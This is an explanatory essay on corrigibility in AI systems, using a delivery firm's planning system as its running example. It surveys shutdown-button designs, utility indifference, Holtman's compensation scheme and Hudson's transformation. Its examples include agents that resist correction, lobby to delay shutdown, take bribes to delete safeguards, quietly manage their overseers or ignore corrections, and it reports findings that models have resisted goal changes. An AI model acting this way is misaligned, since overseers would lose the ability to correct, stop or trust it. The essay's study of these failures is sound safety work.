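The courier's late-parcel penalty shows why. Suppose somebody mistakenly set the penalty to 10 instead of 20, and the firm now wants to fix it. The system currently picks the plan with two late parcels, which scores −320. After the correction it would pick the plan with none, which scores −330 under the current penalty, a loss of 10 points. Now suppose the penalty is correctly set to 20 and a contractor wants to sabotage the system by cutting it to 10. The system would switch from a plan that scores −330 under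 the current penalty to one that scores −340, which is also a loss of 10 points, so the repair and the sabotage are equally bad by the system's present goal.

### What a correctable system has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system with no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent *corrigible* if it does at least four things:

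1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures such as off switches when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems. It therefore creates only agents that are corrigible too.

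The fourth condition matters most for outsourcing. If the courier's system orders a new decision module, the firm must still be able to correct that module after delivery.

Making an agent unsure of its goal, so that it has to learn from people, would not stop it from resisting correction. It would still learn in the way its designers specified, and it would resist if they tried to fix a mistake in that specification. In the paper's example, the agent's goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its designers expect to correct it by telling it that they are unhappy. The agent might discover that drugs produce the most satisfaction, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

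Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because an agent that would gain by misleading people has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Why a simple off switch fails

They then studied a much smaller problem, a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause a press, and should build only successors that obey the button too. Otherwise it should do its normal work. The obvious design gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down after a press.

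Suppose normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down on request is worth *c*, and there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the shutdown button. The agent could give up 5 points of normal work to lower that chance to 10 percent. Not interfering is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c*, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1*c*, so the agent interferes if *c* is below 88.75. If it could instead give up 5 points to raise the chance to 90 percent, it would do so if *c* were above 101.25. The fewer points interference takes, the closer *c* must be to 100 to prevent it, and in practice the value of normal work changes all the time.

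Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had suggested a technique called *utility indifference*, in which the agent keeps the two sides balanced itself. In the version the paper analyses, the agent's score after a press is

shutdown score + (expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score with one)

The agent now expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press or to make its successors obey the button. If a new module ignores the button, the expected shutdown score falls, but the compensation rises by the same amount. The courier's system would therefore choose a module the firm can't stop, rather than one it can, if that saved a single kilometre.

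The compensation can also make the agent press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points on average, but it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. Heads would then be the only outcome without a press, so the formula would assign 10 points to a press as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points either way. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

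### An agent that obeys the button and guards its rule

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) attributes part of this failure to how the earlier work modelled the agent. That work placed the agent's scoring rule outside the world, where nothing could change it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman places the rule inside the world, which gives the agent a reason to protect the whole rule, including the part that makes the agent obey the button.

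When somebody presses the button, Holtman's agent switches to a new rule and receives a one-off compensation:

f = V(old rule) − V(new rule)

The first term is what the agent would have earned by continuing under the old rule, and the second is what it can earn under the new one.

Holtman tested this on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 1 point for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car, until people press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, they press it after step 6.

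Without the compensation, the agent lobbied for delay even when lobbying had little effect. With enough influence, it delayed the press for the factory's whole life. With the compensation, it built petrol cars for six steps, never lobbied, and switched to electric cars after the press. For example, if a factory runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9, ten petrol cars a step are worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 points under the old rule, and ten electric cars a step are worth 100 under the new one. The press therefore brings 100 points in compensation, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it.

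The same agent protected its rule from other changes. When Holtman let it rewrite the value of a car, it made no change that would have altered its behavior.

A large enough bribe could still persuade the agent to accept a change. In one test, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting the compensation formula. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and the modified agent then lobbied against the button. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the rule, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A very high penalty is also dangerous, because the agent might spend heavily on protecting its rule from meteorites, or pay a ransom to anyone who made even a weak threat to alter it.

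Holtman had to make another correction to handle successors. At first the agent was indifferent between building a second assembly line that would obey a stop signal and one that would not. Holtman added a penalty for any situation where an agent following the new rule would do badly, and the agent then chose the line that obeyed. But the penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the rule counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer components they can stop, since their own plans may change. He also suggests that society make such components the cheapest on the market, which would suit a buyer like the courier.

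Holtman says the design meets all the 2015 requirements for the button, but the proofs cover only some of them. The proofs show that the agent follows the old rule before a press and the new one afterwards, as long as nothing in its surroundings forces it or gives it an incentive to change its rule. The claims about leaving the button alone and about successors rest on simulations, informal arguments and physical precautions. Holtman also reports that an agent can meet every requirement and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

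This kind of obedience can also make an agent waste effort. In one run, the agent stopped production to build a faster petrol line just before a button press made the line useless. It knew when the press would come, but the compensation made it plan as if there would be none.

### Accepting changes through the proper channel

An agent that accepted every change would be easy to subvert. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) only requires an agent to accept changes that arrive through *proper channels*, which its designer defines. The agent may avoid other changes, so this definition is closer than the earlier ones to what the courier needs.

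Hudson's method starts by giving the agent a free veto over proper changes. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would serve the original goal if it used the veto. That prediction becomes its reward for the action, whether it uses the veto or not, and it gets a small bonus for accepting changes. Suppose the courier's system can do its normal work, worth 10 points, or spend 2 points on blocking the channel, and the bonus is 1 point:

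| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, veto changes | 10 | 10 |
| Work normally, accept changes | 6 | 11 |
| Block the channel, veto changes | 8 | 8 |
| Block the channel, accept changes | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the system does best by using the veto, but after the transformation it does best by working normally and accepting changes. It then considers only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. It can still plan ahead because that reward is a forecast of long-run results.

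In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with two tiles that could shut it down, one of which counted as a proper channel. The agent could disable either tile. When the proper tile was active, agents trained with the transformation accepted its shutdown in 89 percent of runs in one version of the test and 92 percent in the other. The shutdown signal came only 90 percent of the time, so these agents accepted nearly every signal. Agents trained with each of the four other methods accepted shutdown in less than 10 percent of runs. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that the method also worked on language models writing code, where the researchers applied it through the prompt.

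The theory assumes that the original goal places no value on preventing changes for its own sake, and that blocking the channel always has a downside. A forum post on the method, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, explains that the agent has to use the veto occasionally in training, or its predictions about what follows a veto would become inaccurate. An owner therefore has to give the agent a working veto and rely on training to ensure that the agent almost never uses it.

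A reader of the post objected that the method assumes agents choose actions by what those actions cause, which today's language models may not do. The reader also doubted that trained models pursue their reward at all. The reply was that training probably favours choosing actions this way, and that a model that pursues nothing has less reason to resist correction. The second point is fair, but the first is a prediction that nobody has tested on a very capable model.

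Hudson extends the method to successors by giving the agent a veto over changes to them as well, and by penalizing it for creating any that are not corrigible. This requires a definition of "creating" an agent, which nobody has. For example, a module bought from a contractor is hard to classify because the system ordered it but neither wrote nor trained it.

A system can also accept a change without learning from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system can keep running its update procedure while corrections stop having much effect. For example, it might treat each correction as a patch for a single case. If the courier told such a system to stop neglecting one district, it might start neglecting another.

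### Would a good goal be enough?

A system may need a special rule about correction even if it shares its owner's goals. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a correctly specified goal of human welfare rules out getting rid of people, but does not rule out managing the few who can override the system so that they never do.

The size of the gap depends on how few people hold the override. If ten people hold it and the goal adds up the welfare of a million, losing all the welfare of those ten would lower the total by only 0.001 percent. This assumes that the goal counts everyone equally, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the agent sees no value in oversight as a way to catch its own mistakes. An agent that does see that value has a reason to keep its overseers, and that reason doesn't shrink as the population grows. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how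 many real systems hold their goals as firmly as the argument requires.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a very capable agent might reason its way to endorsing correction, because human trust helps it work with others. It leaves open whether this would be any different from simply having a good goal.

Another approach is to keep the goal from competing with obedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores safety requirements, such as keeping the off switch working, separately from the task and ranks them above it, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of control. The paper proves that this works exactly for a single step. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible after being hacked, which is the same kind of limit as Rice's theorem. The owner therefore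 has to protect the safety scores from contractors in the first place.

### Whose changes count?

All these designs assume that somebody has decided who may press the button or use the channel. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes part of this assumption explicit by calling for agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. For the courier, the most important circumstance is who makes the request.

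A valid signature doesn't show that the signer has the right to set the late-parcel penalty. To judge that, the system needs information in advance, such as a list of keys and what each one may authorise. It can't work this out from its goal, so somebody at the firm has to supply it at the start, much as TUF's users have to get their first root key from outside TUF.

Holtman suggests a stop button design in which an operations centre regularly sends the agent signed permission to keep running, and the agent treats a missing message as a press of the button. This handles a lost connection well, but a thief with the signing key could keep the system running after its owner wanted it stopped.

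The courier can limit the damage by separating the power to stop the system from the power to change its goal. A false goal could do harm for months, whereas a false stop would lose only a day's deliveries. The firm might let any one of three managers stop the vans but require two of them to change the penalty. As with TUF's root keys, a thief would then have to steal two keys to do the worse damage.

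**A disputed owner.** Suppose the firm's two founders send contradictory orders, each validly signed. Better cryptography couldn't determine which order to follow, because both signatures are genuine. That depends on the firm's articles of association or a court's ruling. Until the dispute is settled, the system could keep the last goal that both founders approved and still obey either one's order to stop.

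People other than an agent's owner may also have a claim to correct or stop it. Holtman points out that behaviour the public objects to may be very profitable for the owner, and that emergency services may need to stop a fast and powerful agent without asking the owner first.

A contractor may claim to speak for the owner. For example, the planning module might arrive with a note saying that the managing director wants the penalty cut to 10. The contractor's signature on the note is valid, but it covers only the delivery of modules. Even if the note is true, the system should leave the penalty alone until the order comes from someone on the list, because it can't tell whether a message from anyone else is true.

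The content of an instruction can also be a warning sign. Suppose a system runs a delivery service, and one in 1,000 of the signed instructions it receives comes from a thief. If half of the thieves' instructions would wreck the service, and only one genuine instruction in 10,000 looks that bad, then an instruction that looks that bad has about an 83 percent chance of coming from a thief. But a system with a mistaken goal will also think its owner's correction is bad, so the systems that most need correcting are the worst at judging which corrections are suspicious. A system that doubts an instruction should therefore pause and ask a person rather than fight the change.

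Checking authority solves only part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that software letting an owner withdraw an agent's permissions is in effect a corrigibility mechanism for the whole system, but that no credential check can detect an agent that meets its measured target while defeating the target's purpose. The refund-giving agent, for example, had every permission it needed.

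### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in work it considers seriously wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining or shutdown.

The document also covers a case like the stolen key. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist retraining or shutdown.

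The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. Text in a file, web page or tool output has no authority by default, so a model following the spec would treat the contractor's note as information, not an order. Under the spec, models also should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

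These documents set out what the companies want, but training doesn't guarantee it. Hudson cites research indicating that models have sometimes acted to avoid having their goals changed.

### The danger of perfect obedience

A system that accepts every properly authorised change will obey whoever controls the authorisation. If a thief got two of the courier's three keys, a perfectly corrigible system would obey the thief. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. This means a system can be corrigible and still do harm on request, or do good on average while ignoring every request to stop.

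Anthropic separates refusing from resisting. Claude can refuse to help someone who has stolen its weights, but it should not fight the thief's attempt to retrain it. Refusing protects people from a thief who can only give Claude orders, but much less from one who can retrain it, because retraining could remove the refusals. Claude's constitution acknowledges that ruling out resistance will lead to worse outcomes in cases where resistance would have been right. Anthropic accepts this because people cannot yet verify an AI's motives well enough to let it decide when to resist.

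For now, relying on authorization keys seems better than letting a system decide for itself which owners deserve obedience. Firms already know how to make a stolen key less dangerous by splitting authority, replacing keys and keeping backups that no single person can alter. A system needs sound goals to judge its owners well, and a contractor may already have changed those goals.
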